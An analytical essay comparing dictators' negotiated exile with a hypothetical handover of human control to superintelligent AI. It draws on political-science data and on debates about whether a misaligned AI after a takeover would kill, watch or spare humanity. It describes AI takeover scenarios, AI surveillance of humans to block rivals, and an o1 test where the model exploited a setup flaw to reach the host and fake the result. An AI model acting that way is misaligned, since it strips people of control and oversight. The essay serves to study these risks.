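# Why a deposed ruler's safe exit is a poor model for humanity's handover to AI

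## What is a ruler's safe exit, and why compare it with a handover to AI?

A safe exit is an arrangement in which a ruler gives up power and escapes punishment. It can be an amnesty, a protected retirement at home, or exile in a country that the new rulers do not control. Diplomats have often used exile to get bad leaders out of office when the alternative seemed likely to be a massacre or a civil war. Political scientists have studied when rulers accept such offers, how they fare afterwards, and what problems letting them go causes the new government.

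The practice suggests a hope that, if AI comes to outmatch people at nearly everything, humanity could step down as some dictators have, giving up the final say over the future and living on in comfort. No author seems to have set out this comparison at length. It has to draw on two separate bodies of work, one on deposed rulers and the other on how humans might lose control to AI or give it up.

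### How exile works

The political scientist Daniel Krcmaric opens *The Justice Dilemma*, his 2020 book on leaders and exile, with Idi Amin's escape from Uganda. By 1979 Amin had presided over the killing of some 300,000 people and started a war with Tanzania, and Ugandan rebels and their Tanzanian allies were closing in on the capital. He boarded a plane with his family, stopped briefly in Libya and settled in a villa in Jeddah, Saudi Arabia. A journalist who found him there reported that he swam at the Hilton in the mornings, had massages at a second hotel and ate lunch at a third. Amin did not need a promise from the people who had beaten him, because they could not reach him in Saudi Arabia.

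Distance matters this much because of what scholars of war call the credible commitment problem. *The Price of Justice*, an early working paper by Krcmaric (2014), applies it to rulers. A ruler and an opposition may both prefer a settlement to more fighting. But a ruler who steps down and stays at home hands the army to the opposition, which can then break its promises because nobody can enforce them. A ruler who foresees this keeps fighting, even when defeat is close to certain. Exile gets around the problem because the ruler's safety then depends on the opposition's reach, meaning the places and people it can find and act upon, rather than on its restraint.

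Charles Taylor's exile failed because it protected him from his Liberian enemies but not from others who wanted him tried. Taylor, whose forces had committed widespread atrocities in Liberia and Sierra Leone, gave up the Liberian presidency in 2003 in return for a haven in Nigeria. Nigeria's president, Olusegun Obasanjo, announced that he would not turn Taylor over to an international court. Human rights groups and Western governments, including some that had helped arrange the deal, then pressed Nigeria to hand him over. President George W. Bush refused to meet Obasanjo until Nigeria gave Taylor up. Nigeria gave way in 2006, and a UN-sponsored court later sentenced Taylor to fifty years in prison. As Krcmaric points out, Nigeria had almost nothing to gain from sheltering Taylor, so it did not take much pressure to change its position.

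A later deal was meant to close that gap with written guarantees. Yahya Jammeh, the longtime ruler of Gambia, lost an election in December 2016 and refused to leave. The West African bloc ECOWAS threatened to remove him by force. It also issued a joint statement with the African Union and the United Nations, pledging to respect Jammeh's "security and rights" and promising that no country would suffer for taking him in. Jammeh flew to Equatorial Guinea in January 2017, as Krcmaric and Abel Escribà-Folch recounted that month in *Where do ousted dictators go?* (Good Authority, 2017).

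### The bargain in numbers

A small example, with made-up numbers, shows when a ruler should take such an offer. Suppose that a ruler who fights keeps power with probability 0.3. Power is worth 10 to the ruler, a safe exile 4, and punishment 0. Fighting is then worth

0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 0 = 3.

Let h be the probability, in the ruler's view, that the promise of safety will be kept. Exile is worth 4 to the ruler if the promise is kept and 0 if it is broken, so the offer has an expected value of 4h. Staying is worth 3, so the ruler does better to leave if 4h exceeds 3, which means h must be greater than 0.75.

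The rival would lose 5 in a fight, counting lives, money and ruined cities, even if it won. It would lose 1 by letting the ruler go, because a former ruler living abroad is a nuisance and perhaps a threat. The rival is therefore better off by 4 if the ruler accepts exile. Both sides gain, provided the ruler thinks the promise has more than a 75% chance of holding.

More generally, let p be the chance of winning the fight, W the value of power and E the value of a safe exile, with punishment still at 0. The ruler should leave when

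h > pW / E.

Weak rulers can therefore accept less reliable promises. With p at 0.1, an h of just over 0.25 is enough. With p at 0.4, the threshold reaches 1, so even a certain promise would not make leaving the better choice. But weakness also reduces what a ruler can demand. As p falls, the rival's expected loss from fighting usually falls too, and once that loss is below 1, the rival has no reason to offer exile. These bargains occur in the middle range, where the ruler will probably lose but can still inflict serious losses on the rival.

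Escribà-Folch (2008), in *El destino de los dictadores tras el poder* ("The fate of dictators after power"), built a similar but fuller model. His h is narrower, covering only the chance that another country takes the ruler in and does not send the ruler back. His game also starts later, after the ruler has fallen, and the opposition moves first. It can pardon or kill the ruler, or set out to punish the ruler by trial, prison or house arrest. The ruler can choose among submitting, fighting and fleeing only if the opposition sets out to punish.

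Because of this order of moves, an opposition that expects an escape to succeed may prefer to kill the ruler before he leaves. Escribà-Folch found some support for this in the historical record. He took a large share of dictatorships in a region as a sign that a fallen dictator could easily find a haven there. Rulers in such regions were no more likely to go into exile, but the victors were significantly more likely to execute them. The measure is crude, and regions full of dictatorships may be more violent for other reasons. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a better escape route always makes the loser safer.

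### What became of exiled rulers

Exile has never been the usual end of a dictator's career. Escribà-Folch traced 515 autocrats who ruled between 1946 and 2000. Of these, 40.4% stayed in their countries unpunished, 19.2% went into exile, 12.6% faced trial, prison or house arrest, and 6.2% died by assassination or summary execution. (His total also includes rulers who died naturally in office or still held it when the period closed.)

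He and Krcmaric then recorded the destinations of all dictators who had gone into exile since 1946, which spanned 52 countries. They found that exile was becoming less common. By 2012, fewer than 10% of ousted dictators went abroad, according to Good Authority.

Krcmaric (2018), in *Should I Stay or Should I Go?*, traced the change to "culpable" leaders, meaning those who presided over mass atrocities. He found that they used to go into exile at virtually the same rate as other leaders, but are now about six times less likely to flee. He puts the turning point in 1998, when governments signed the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC) and Britain arrested Augusto Pinochet, the former ruler of Chile. No foreign state had previously arrested a former leader for international crimes.

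In the working paper, which gives an estimate of seven times rather than six, Krcmaric used one observation per leader per year from 1960 to 2010. He counted a leader as culpable from the year in which state agents began a campaign that deliberately killed at least 1,000 noncombatants. He then estimated the chance of exile in a given year, controlling for civil war, attempted revolutions, democracy and closeness to the West. Culpability made no detectable difference before 1998 and a large one afterwards. He also tested for the sharpest break in the exile rate of culpable leaders, without fixing a date in advance, and found it at 1997, the last year before Pinochet's arrest.

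The end of the Cold War is an obvious rival explanation, since the superpowers then lost a reason to shelter their old clients. Krcmaric checked this by looking only at 1989 to 1997, and again found no effect of culpability. This helps rule out the rival explanation, but the test is weak because it covers only nine years of a rare event.

In the example, the threat of foreign prosecution lowers h. A ruler who puts h at 0.9 values exile at 3.6 and leaves. If h drops to 0.6, exile is worth 2.4 and the ruler fights, even though the balance of forces and the rival's offer have not changed. Muammar Gaddafi of Libya seems to fit. Several states offered him sanctuary in 2011, but the ICC had issued a warrant for his arrest, and he fought until he died. Zine El Abidine Ben Ali of Tunisia, who had used much less force against protesters that year, fled. Mediators cannot easily raise h again by promising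 not to prosecute, because a court can still indict the ruler later and governments can pressure the host, as Taylor found out.

Krcmaric reports in the book that, since the late 1990s, civil wars have been half as likely to end when a culpable leader is in power. He also finds a benefit: leaders have become over six times less likely to start mass killings, which he attributes to their wish to keep a safe exit available. By contrast, an earlier formal model by Gilligan implied that the ICC does not prolong dictators' reigns. Krcmaric responds that Gilligan assumed a host faces no consequences for sheltering a wanted leader, whereas Nigeria did face them.

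Chicago Policy Review's *Intermestic Dynamics of Power Transitions in Dictatorships* (2017) summarizes a starker estimate by another research team. Where the ICC is weak, the probability that a culpable dictator leaves office rises from around 50% to over 90% as civilian deaths from a violent domestic opposition rise from zero to 12,623. The probability stays barely above zero where the ICC is strong, however many people die. That near-zero estimate is hard to reconcile with the few culpable leaders who still leave, so Krcmaric's sixfold drop is probably the safer figure.

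Some researchers doubt even that. In *The Post-Exile Fate of Leaders*, Kubota, Hidaka and Yukawa (2022) followed 91 leaders who went into exile after upheavals between 1970 and 2014. If abusive rulers had stopped leaving, later exiles should have cleaner records than earlier ones, but they found no sign of this. However, they studied only leaders who went into exile, and they used a general five-point scale of human rights abuse, while Krcmaric used a threshold of mass killing. Their result is a reason for caution about the trend, but it falls well short of refuting it.

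Of the 91 leaders, 58% eventually went home, most of them with their government's permission, and about a third faced prosecution at home while they were abroad. *Life after exile* (Hidaka, Kubota and Yukawa, 2025), a later version of the study, concludes that most exiled leaders return and "resume power". That phrase must include lesser offices, because in the 2022 data only 19% of the leaders who returned became head of state again. Among those who died in exile, assassins killed only two, so the promise of physical safety, at least, has mostly held for those who relied on it. How far this applies to other rulers is unclear, since those who expected betrayal presumably stayed and fought.

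The exile's advantages here harm the victor. Almost half of the 91 leaders influenced politics at home from abroad. In *I'll Be Back?*, Krcmaric and Escribà-Folch (2023) compared cases in which leaders escaped into exile with cases in which leaders died violently, and found more political instability where the leader had escaped. The cost of 1 in the example represents this trouble, and in some countries it must have been much higher.

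The latest cases are all flights from a collapsing government. Sheikh Hasina of Bangladesh, whom protesters ousted in 2024, was still in New Delhi in November 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Bangladesh considers moving ICJ for Sheikh Hasina's extradition from India* (2026). Andry Rajoelina of Madagascar left on a French military plane in October 2025 and now lives mostly in Dubai, while some of his former aides are in prison, according to allAfrica's *Madagascar* (2026). Bashar Assad of Syria left in December 2024, after more than a decade of civil war, although Krcmaric had long used him as an example of a leader too culpable to leave. Perry's *Bashar Assad’s lonely Moscow exile* (2026) describes him as living under guard between a penthouse and a villa.

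### From rulers to humanity

The comparison with AI is clearer if we separate three ways in which humans could stop being in charge. In a handover, which some writers call a "handoff", humans choose to give AI the final say over humanity's future. In a takeover, AI takes that power by force or deception, without humans choosing to give it up. In gradual disempowerment, humans lose control through many small delegations, with no single decision to give it up. For example, a company lets software set its prices, a ministry lets it draft the rules, and an army lets it choose targets, and after some years nobody is able to take the work back. Only a handover has the form of a bargain, so it is the natural counterpart to a ruler's safe exit.

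The case for this hope assumes that superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task, is coming, and that people are not confident of controlling it. Humans still run the power stations, chip factories and armies. An AI that wanted control would lose something by seizing these, just as the rival in the example loses 5 by fighting, so it might well prefer a peaceful transfer. What humans would ask for in return seems small compared with what a superintelligence could produce. Amin got his villa after some 300,000 deaths, and most people have done nothing remotely like that. Humans also build and train their successor, as no dictator did, and could try to make it trustworthy before it has any power to abuse.

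Perhaps the best argument for the hope is that most people have never ruled anything. A dictator who goes into exile loses a palace and an army, but an ordinary person who lives well under somebody else's decisions might hardly notice the change.

The dictator in the example valued exile at 4 and power at 10, but someone who cares mostly about ordinary good lives might value a safe retirement for humanity at 9 on the same scale. If refusing the deal left humanity a 0.3 chance of staying in control, the threshold for h would be 3/9, so the deal would be worth taking if the promise had a better than one-in-three chance of holding.

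Anyone who thinks that humans can keep control by refusing to build such systems, or by building them slowly, will get a very different answer from the same formula. If p is 0.95, the threshold is 9.5/9, which is more than 1, so even a perfectly reliable promise would not justify the exchange. A person's view of a handover on these terms therefore depends heavily on how likely they think humans are to stay in control without one. Research on exile can't help estimate that probability, but it can help with the other side of the inequality by showing what had to be true for a ruler's h to be high.

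### What the bargain takes for granted

A ruler's exit spares few people. Amin left with his family on a single plane, and a villa was enough to house them. Escribà-Folch and Krcmaric count exiles by individual leader because each deal concerns one leader. Humanity is more than eight billion people who need farmland, water and a breathable atmosphere. The hope that an AI would spare them therefore depends on the AI seeing that as a small sacrifice, which we can't judge from how little it took to house one ruler's family.

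A safe exit also requires someone who can accept it. Jammeh could agree to the terms and carry them out by getting on a plane, even if the followers who stayed behind had no say. Nobody has the authority to surrender on behalf of humanity, and a government or company that claimed to do so would be giving away something that mostly belongs to other people.

A deposed ruler needs a place to go. Amin was safe in Saudi Arabia because the new government in Kampala could not reach him there. Taylor lost his haven as soon as more powerful states took an interest in him. An exile's safety depends on how well the haven can keep out the strongest party that wants to reach him, and a superintelligence might be stronger than every possible host combined.

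The ruler also has to choose while there is still something to give up. When ECOWAS came to terms with Jammeh, he was still in office, and removing him would have taken an invasion. In the example, the ruler's bargaining power comes from the 0.3 chance of winning and the rival's cost of 5. Without them, the ruler could still ask for mercy but would have nothing to trade for it. In a takeover, humans might never receive an offer, and under gradual disempowerment they could use up their bargaining power years before anybody thought of bargaining.

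The victor also needs a reason to keep its word. Before the ruler leaves, promising safety spares the rival a loss of 4 units. Once the ruler has gone, the rival already has that benefit, and keeping the promise only leaves it 1 unit worse off. A human victor may still keep the promise because hunting somebody down abroad is too much trouble, or because it wants to coax out the next dictator with the same offer. These reasons are not part of the bargain itself, and an AI that had won might not share them.

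## Would it cost an AI little to spare a whole species?

A villa and a pension cost a new regime almost nothing. People who expect humanity to fare as well as Amin did often argue that sparing our species would likewise take only a small share of a superintelligence's resources, because it could draw on the whole Solar System and eventually other stars. The arithmetic mostly supports them, but an AI would still need a reason to set those resources aside for us.

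### The price in sunlight

The Sun radiates about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts in all directions. Earth has a radius r of about 6.4 million meters and orbits at a distance d of about 150 billion meters, so the share of sunlight that it intercepts is

πr² / 4πd² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰,

or about 4.5 parts in ten billion. People need far less than that.

| What the AI would leave to humans | Watts | Share of the Sun's output |
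|---|---|---|
| All the sunlight that reaches Earth | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ | 4.5 parts in 10¹⁰ |
| The energy that people now use | 2 × 10¹³ | 5 parts in 10¹⁴ |
| The energy that eight billion human bodies burn | 8 × 10¹¹ | 2 parts in 10¹⁵ |

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, allows 100 watts for each human body in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024). Growing food takes more energy, since crops store only around a hundredth of the light that falls on them. Even a hundredfold increase would keep humanity's share of the Sun's output below one part in a trillion.

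An AI that wanted as much energy as possible might surround the Sun with collectors, forming a Dyson sphere. To spare Earth, it would have to leave a gap for sunlight. If the collectors orbited at Mercury's distance, the gap would need to be about 30,000 times larger than the patch of the sphere that Earth covers as seen from the Sun, because Earth receives light from the Sun's whole disk. The gap would still be only about 14 millionths of the sphere, and collectors farther out could catch most of the light that passed through it.

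### What a delay would cost

If an AI spared humanity, the sunlight it gave up would probably matter less than the delay to its expansion. An AI that came to power on Earth would start with Earth's mines, factories and power stations, since everything else in the Solar System is much farther away. Using them all as fast as possible would help it expand sooner, and protecting the people who live here would slow it down.

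Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) that an indifferent AI could harvest both the asteroids and the living world. He recalled that burning a square meter of living matter yields about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on the same area, though he had not checked the figure for years. The extra energy would let the AI move faster, which matters if it has very large ambitions, because the expansion of the universe keeps carrying galaxies out of reach.

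Paul Christiano, a researcher who helped develop the standard method of training AI on human feedback, replied in the comments that keeping Earth livable would slow an AI down by more like a month than a year. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), written for the AI safety research group Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt says he thinks the delay would probably be less than a month and would forfeit well under a billionth of the resources that AIs could eventually reach. That seems plausible, because the galaxies move out of reach over billions of years, and a month is less than a hundred-billionth of ten billion years.

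The delay arises mainly because fast-growing industry could make Earth too hot to live on. Nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat, and a planet can shed extra heat only by getting warmer and radiating more into space. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) estimates that an Earth-like planet whose energy use grows by about 1% a year may become uninhabitable within about 1,000 years, whatever the source of the energy. As a rough check, a thousand years of 1% growth would multiply humanity's energy use of 2 × 10¹³ watts by about 21,000, to more than twice the sunlight that Earth intercepts.

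AI-run industry could grow much faster. If its energy use started at the present human level and doubled every year, it would match all the sunlight reaching Earth in about 13 years. To keep people alive outdoors, the AI would have to limit its industry on Earth well before then and move the rest into space. Christiano considers this kind of damage a more important and more plausible danger than a Dyson sphere.

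A month's delay is trivial for an AI with no rivals but might be ruinous in a race. Suppose two AIs each double their industry every month, and one pauses for a month to protect Earth. Its industry will then be half the size of its rival's, and it may lose a war it would otherwise have drawn. Christiano thinks conflict between AIs is the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover.

### Why would an AI pay even a tiny price?

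Yudkowsky's essay argues against enthusiasts for fast AI development who say that superintelligences will leave Earth alone because the Solar System is so big. He compares the fraction of the Sun's light that reaches Earth to the same fraction of luxury-goods billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion, which is about $77. Arnault will not send a stranger $77 just because he wouldn't miss it. If he did send it, his desire to give would explain the gift far better than his wealth would. An AI that left a gap in its solar collectors to let sunlight reach Earth would have slightly less energy for everything else. It would have no reason to accept that loss unless its goals gave some weight to life on Earth.

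When the forum LessWrong reposted *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, one reader objected that Arnault does give to charity, and another put the total at around $100 million. Another objection was that Arnault can't afford to be generous to everyone, since sending $77 to each person alive would cost him over $600 billion, whereas humanity would be asking the AI for only one Earth. These are fair complaints about the example, but the argument Yudkowsky was attacking still fails. The objections all depend on Arnault having some generosity to begin with, and the size of the Solar System is no evidence that an AI would have any.

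An AI would gain more by trading with humans than by taking their sunlight only if humans could use that sunlight to produce more of what it wanted than its own machines could. Yudkowsky thinks that would be surprising. Economists since David Ricardo have shown that two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at producing everything. In Yudkowsky's example, one country needs 26 hours of labor to make 30 hot dogs and 30 buns, and a less productive neighbor needs 50. If each concentrates on what it does relatively well and they trade, they need only 25 and 45 hours. But these are gains over leaving each other alone, and the stronger country might gain even more by taking its neighbor's land.

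Horses are the usual precedent. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss them in the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, under the heading *But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?* After cars arrived, the horse population fell by more than 80% from its peak around 1910. People kept some of the remaining horses for work and others out of fondness. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AIs to find better uses for the matter and energy that keep humans alive, and so think our survival would depend on something like fondness.

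Yudkowsky also has to explain why an AI would want all the sunlight instead of stopping at a few gigawatts. He argues that companies train AI to solve hard problems, and that this selects for tenacity. He cites a security test of OpenAI's 2024 model o1 in which the target program had failed to start because of a fault in the test setup. The model found a second fault that gave it access to the machine running the test, and used that access to start a new copy of the target with a command that printed the answer. The episode is good evidence that training can produce persistence on an assigned task, but much weaker evidence that a system would go on to want a star's entire output.

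His more general argument is better. An AI may have many goals, most of them easy to satisfy, but if more energy would always advance even one of them a little further, the AI has a reason to keep collecting it. Likewise, if all but one of a group of AIs are content with little, the remaining one still has a reason to collect more. A world of modest AIs would therefore need some way to stop an ambitious one from appearing, although the argument doesn't show that such an AI is inevitable.

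### Would slight concern be enough?

Christiano had already challenged the pessimists in 2023, in his replies to Soares. He argued that killing humans would gain an AI only a billionth to a trillionth of its resources, so even a tiny preference for keeping them alive could outweigh the gain. He did not claim that the small gain would protect humans without such a preference. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and he noted that people would collectively spend much more than that on many minor goals, including treating fictional characters well.

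*What are the best arguments for/against AIs being “slightly ‘nice’”?* (2024) reprints a longer exchange in which he explained why he expected such a preference. Humans are our only example of a highly intelligent species, and he estimates that they would devote more than a millionth of their resources to giving weaker creatures what they want. Anyone confident that an AI would devote less than a trillionth must think it would be a million times less kind than humans. AI systems also learn from human writing, and their training rewards them for at least appearing kind.

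One example is weak evidence, and humans have wiped out many species while caring about them slightly. An AI could also learn to appear kind without being kind. Still, Christiano's argument needs only a reasonable chance that an AI would care about us very weakly, while Yudkowsky's needs near certainty that it wouldn't care in any useful way. That near certainty looks hard to justify on the evidence in this exchange.

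Soares replied that concern comes in many forms, most of which would not help us. For example, if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on granting people's wishes, only the most careful people might manage to use their wishes without ruining themselves. Christiano answered that ordinary helpers change their approach when the creatures they are helping plainly hate it, so a helper would not need a perfect theory of human welfare to avoid killing everyone. Soares said the conversation had made him think it somewhat more likely that a misaligned AI would keep people around and warp them to suit its preferences, instead of killing them.

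Oliver Habryka, another participant, doubted that concern for the people who happen to exist would survive much reflection. A very capable AI might start out with something like human kindness and conclude that creating other minds in our place would be kinder. Christiano took this as a claim about where moral reflection leads, and did not believe that humans, given time to think, would abandon nearly all their concern for existing creatures.

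In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another part of their book's online supplement, Soares and Yudkowsky compare an AI's concern for humans with our concern for nature. Even a keen conservationist might remove the mosquitoes that kill children, and an AI that wanted to preserve humanity might likewise want to change it. The AI might also count nearly all living things equally as people and build a paradise for nematodes, tiny worms that are the most numerous animals. Or it might copy human brains into a computer to save space and leave the copies to run their own affairs. The first copies to master their new surroundings could then rule the rest forever.

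The authors offer these examples as illustrations, not forecasts. *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?* calls it "overwhelmingly more likely that AI kills everyone", but accepts that survival is possible. The examples make a more persuasive case against a comfortable retirement than against survival, since in many of them humans, or copies of them, live on. But comfort was part of exile's appeal. Amin could recognize his life in Jeddah as pleasant, and an AI could devote far more resources to people than a villa requires without giving them a life they could recognize that way.

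An AI that cares slightly about people might also refuse to give up a small share of its resources for them. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes imagined an AI that loses 1 unit of value for each person it kills and gains 1,000 units from each star it uses. Killing eight billion people would lose it as much value as it gains from eight million stars, so it would give up the Sun's whole output to keep them alive. But suppose it could reach a billion galaxies, each with a hundred billion stars. One galaxy, a billionth of the total, would be worth over 10,000 times as much to the AI as everyone on Earth. If protecting Earth caused a delay that made it lose one galaxy, it would let everyone die.

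The answer changes if each extra star matters less to the AI than the one before, as an extra dollar usually matters less to a billionaire. The AI would then have little use for the billionth galaxy and might give it up for a minor goal. The answer could also change if the AI had many separate goals and set aside resources for each. So Christiano's argument requires an AI that cares about humans more than about the resources it would give up to spare them, cares in a way that humans could live with, and has no stronger motive for killing them. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument requires an AI that fails at least one of these conditions and wants enough resources that it eventually takes Earth's. They think that failure is close to certain. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so neither argument can be checked against the goals of a real one.

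### Greenblatt's estimate of the deaths

Greenblatt estimated that if misaligned AIs seized effectively all power, about half of all people would die and the chance of human extinction would be about 25%.

He began with industrial expansion, and gave an 85% chance that the AIs would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive. The motive might come from their own preferences, or from another power, such as an alien civilization, that would reward them for it. He gave a 20% chance that a slight motive would not be enough, because the AIs might be too impatient to accept a delay, be too busy racing one another, or never get around to such a minor goal. The chance that a slight motive exists and is enough is therefore about 70%. After adjusting for possible stronger concern, and for AIs that don't want to expand quickly, he put the chance that industrial expansion kills a large fraction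 of humanity at 25%, and the chance that it kills everyone at 15%.

AIs might also actively want to kill people, or to alter them so much that it amounts to killing them. Greenblatt thinks this unlikely and adds a 4% chance of extinction for it. The seizure of power itself worries him more. If industrial expansion does not cause extinction, he expects the takeover to kill about a quarter of humanity on average, with a 5% chance that it kills everyone. Adding up the routes to extinction gives roughly 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die, so the expected share of deaths is

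0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.5.

Greenblatt describes his notes as low-effort and very speculative, and the result depends heavily on his 85% estimate. The commenter who imagined the AI with its stars agrees with most of his reasoning but could not honestly put the chance of even slight concern above 10–15%. If we replace 85% with 15% and keep the 20% unchanged, slight concern saves people from industrial expansion in only 12% of cases.

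Greenblatt accepts that keeping humans alive would take almost none of an AI's resources in the long run, but this is poor protection, since he still expects billions of deaths, many of them from the struggle for power. Preserving the places where people live could also take far more resources than keeping them alive. He notes that an AI with very slight concern for humans might boil the oceans and keep people in a shelter. Storing them as digital copies could take even less, perhaps a trillionth of the AI's resources or less.

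These estimates are for a takeover, so they can't simply be used as h, the chance that an AI would keep its promise after a handover. People who chose to hand over power might first have made sure the AI cared about them, or might wrongly have believed they had.

*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an essay on LessWrong, gives a more hopeful forecast. It treats human survival as likely if AIs endorse human welfare at least slightly. People would live well on relatively few resources and never regain control of the future, which is close to a comfortable exile. But the essay also lists catastrophic harm and extinction during the transition as remaining risks, so only people who survived the transition would have that life.

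### Would the survivors cause trouble?

A new government usually worries less about the cost of a deposed ruler's upkeep than that the ruler might plot a return or give its opponents somebody to rally around. Krcmaric and Escribà-Folch linked exiled leaders to instability at home, both by comparing leaders who escaped with leaders who were killed and by studying civil conflicts, coups and protests across countries. The comparison with killed leaders is closer to the choice that a victorious AI would face. It is also less open to the objection that unstable countries are the ones that drive their leaders abroad.

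Humanity would probably stand little chance of defeating a superintelligence directly, but it might build another one. Soares considers this a separate reason for even an indifferent AI to kill us. People who had just built one superintelligence would still have much of the knowledge needed to build a second, which could be a serious rival. He thinks killing everyone would be easier than watching everyone, especially if people were trying to avoid being watched.

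Christiano doubts that watching humans would be hard for a very powerful AI. He thinks even a moderately advanced civilization could reduce the chance of serious trouble from humans to well below one in a billion using much less than a trillionth of its resources. Carl Shulman, another researcher in the same discussion, suggested that the AI could assign several superintelligent guards to each person. If each person had ten guards and each guard used a kilowatt, the guards would need 8 × 10¹³ watts, or about 2 parts in 10¹³ of the Sun's output. That is four times what humanity now uses, but a tiny fraction of the sunlight that Earth intercepts.

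Exiled rulers are hard to control partly because another government protects them and they still have supporters at home. Humans under an AI's supervision might have no such protector. The AI could also stop people from building a rival, without killing anyone, by removing advanced chips and the factories that make them. People would then survive but be permanently banned from using much of modern technology, a harsher restriction than most exiles face.

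All this is easier for an AI that already commands a large share of the Sun's energy. An AI that had only just won might have few machines to spare for guarding people and might not be sure of keeping power. Greenblatt thinks such an AI could improve its odds by killing most people, and Christiano also sees more danger of this from weak AIs than from very powerful ones. Sparing humanity could therefore be a heavy burden in the first months, even if it would be a negligible one a century later.

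## Who could accept terms for humanity, and whom would they cover?

Humanity would have to give up much more than Jammeh, who only had to board a plane. An AI that offered people safety in exchange for control would probably want armies to stand down, owners to hand over power stations and chip factories, and everyone to refrain from building a second superintelligence. Anyone who accepted these terms for humanity would need the right to make such concessions and the power to make other people comply.

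### The candidates

An AI company would probably hear the offer first, since it would have trained the AI and might own the computers it ran on. The company could make many promises about its own models, such as what they may control and whether to switch them off. It could give an AI free use of its data centers without asking anyone. But it can't make promises on behalf of its competitors, let alone an army, and most people would not want it to speak for them. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 74% of American adults had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and only 3% had a lot.

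OpenAI has made a public commitment in the other direction. Its *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November 2026 during a public dispute over handing power to AI, supports limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. OpenAI could respect such a limit in its own work, but a competitor that ignored it might get ahead.

A national government could promise more, because it commands an army and can seize data centers. But it may be unable to bind its own courts. *The Narrowing Path*, Kim's study of rebel leaders who go into exile, notes that Nepal's Supreme Court rejected an amnesty for Maoist rebels in 2015, and that courts in Sierra Leone and Argentina struck down amnesties already in force. Joseph Kony, who led the Lord's Resistance Army in Uganda, reportedly abandoned peace talks after realizing that an amnesty would not protect him from the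 International Criminal Court. An AI would have similar reasons to doubt a president who promised that humans would never try to take power back. A president also cannot surrender other countries' territory.

Nearly every country belongs to the United Nations, so its agreement would look the most like humanity's. In practice it could offer a declaration and perhaps some inspectors. The General Assembly can only make recommendations on matters like this. The Security Council can make binding decisions, but any of its five permanent members can veto them, and it relies on member states for troops.

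A treaty between the United States and China would probably be worth the most to an AI. The two countries have the leading AI companies and the largest military budgets, and if they agreed to stop building rival systems and to stop others from doing so, the agreement might hold for years. But about four in five people live in other countries, and under international law a treaty can't bind a state that hasn't consented to it. Surrendering to AI on everyone's behalf is also a far bigger job than regulating it, and *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025), a Pew survey of 25 countries, found that more people trusted their own country and the European Union to regulate AI than trusted the United States or China.

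Governments sometimes surrender for people they haven't consulted, as Japan's did in 1945 for some 70 million people. Nearly all Japanese soldiers obeyed because they recognized the authority of the emperor and the chain of command. Humanity has no comparable leader or chain of command.

Japan also regained its independence in 1952, whereas a handover to a superintelligence might never end. It would then bind people who are not yet born and cannot consent. England's Parliament tried to bind future generations in 1689, when it submitted to William and Mary on behalf of its heirs and posterity forever. Thomas Paine objected in *Rights of Man* (1791) that no generation has the right to bind all later ones. Later parliaments changed the settlement anyway, but people living under a superintelligence might have no way to change theirs.

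Future people's inability to consent doesn't settle the matter in favor of refusing, because they can't consent to the risks of humans staying in charge either. If refusing a good offer led to extinction, there would be no future people to object. Their absence is better treated as a reason to prefer arrangements they could undo, and a comfortable exile under a superintelligence doesn't seem to be one.

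### Would people agree to it?

Polls in 2025 and 2026 mostly asked about roles for AI much more modest than permanent rule, and even those were unpopular. For *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025), Pew Research Center asked 5,023 American adults in June 2025 whether AI should play a big role, a small role or no role at all in various tasks. For "making decisions about how to govern the country", 60% chose no role, 23% a small role and 4% a big one. By comparison, 74% wanted AI to have some part in forecasting the weather. The respondents came from a panel that Pew recruits by randomly sampling home addresses.

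In a poll by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, about 8 in 10 American adults said it was "extremely" or "very" important for their government to ensure that AI stays under human control (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). People can easily call something important when the question mentions no drawbacks. But only about half gave the same answer about promoting technological innovation, so they were not just agreeing with everything on the list.

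The results most favorable to a handover come from the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a nonprofit that runs regular surveys called Global Dialogues. CIP's *How the World Lives with AI* reports that in 2025, 58% of participants trusted AI chatbots more than their elected representatives, and 37% agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their government representatives. Agreement that AI could make better decisions rose slightly from one round to the next between March and August, according to CIP's *A global snapshot of trust and AI*, which draws on rounds of about 1,000 people each.

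This is weak evidence that people want AI to rule. In a later round, CIP asked 1,103 people in 69 countries how they would most like community decisions handled. Only 3.7% chose an AI deciding on their behalf, while 49.7% chose an AI that helps them understand the issues and leaves the decision to them. Yet 36.6% of people in the same round thought that AI could decide better for them than elected representatives, about ten times as many as wanted it to decide. Asked to assume that AI decides more accurately than humans, 65.8% still said it should never decide "the rules everyone lives under". The participants joined online and two-thirds were under 35, so they don't represent the world's population. They are probably more comfortable with AI than most people, so the share of the world's population that wants AI to decide may be even lower than 3.7%.

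Opinion could change quickly if AI became much better at governing or if the alternative looked like war. Even then, majority support would not be the same as consent, because people who voted against a handover would have to live under it too.

### Whom an exile leaves behind

Kim found that 101 of 439 rebel leaders active between 1989 and 2017 had gone into exile at least once. Some kept leading their groups from abroad. The Afghan commander Gulbuddin Hekmatyar did so for 22 years, which made the war safer for him but not for the fighters still in Afghanistan.

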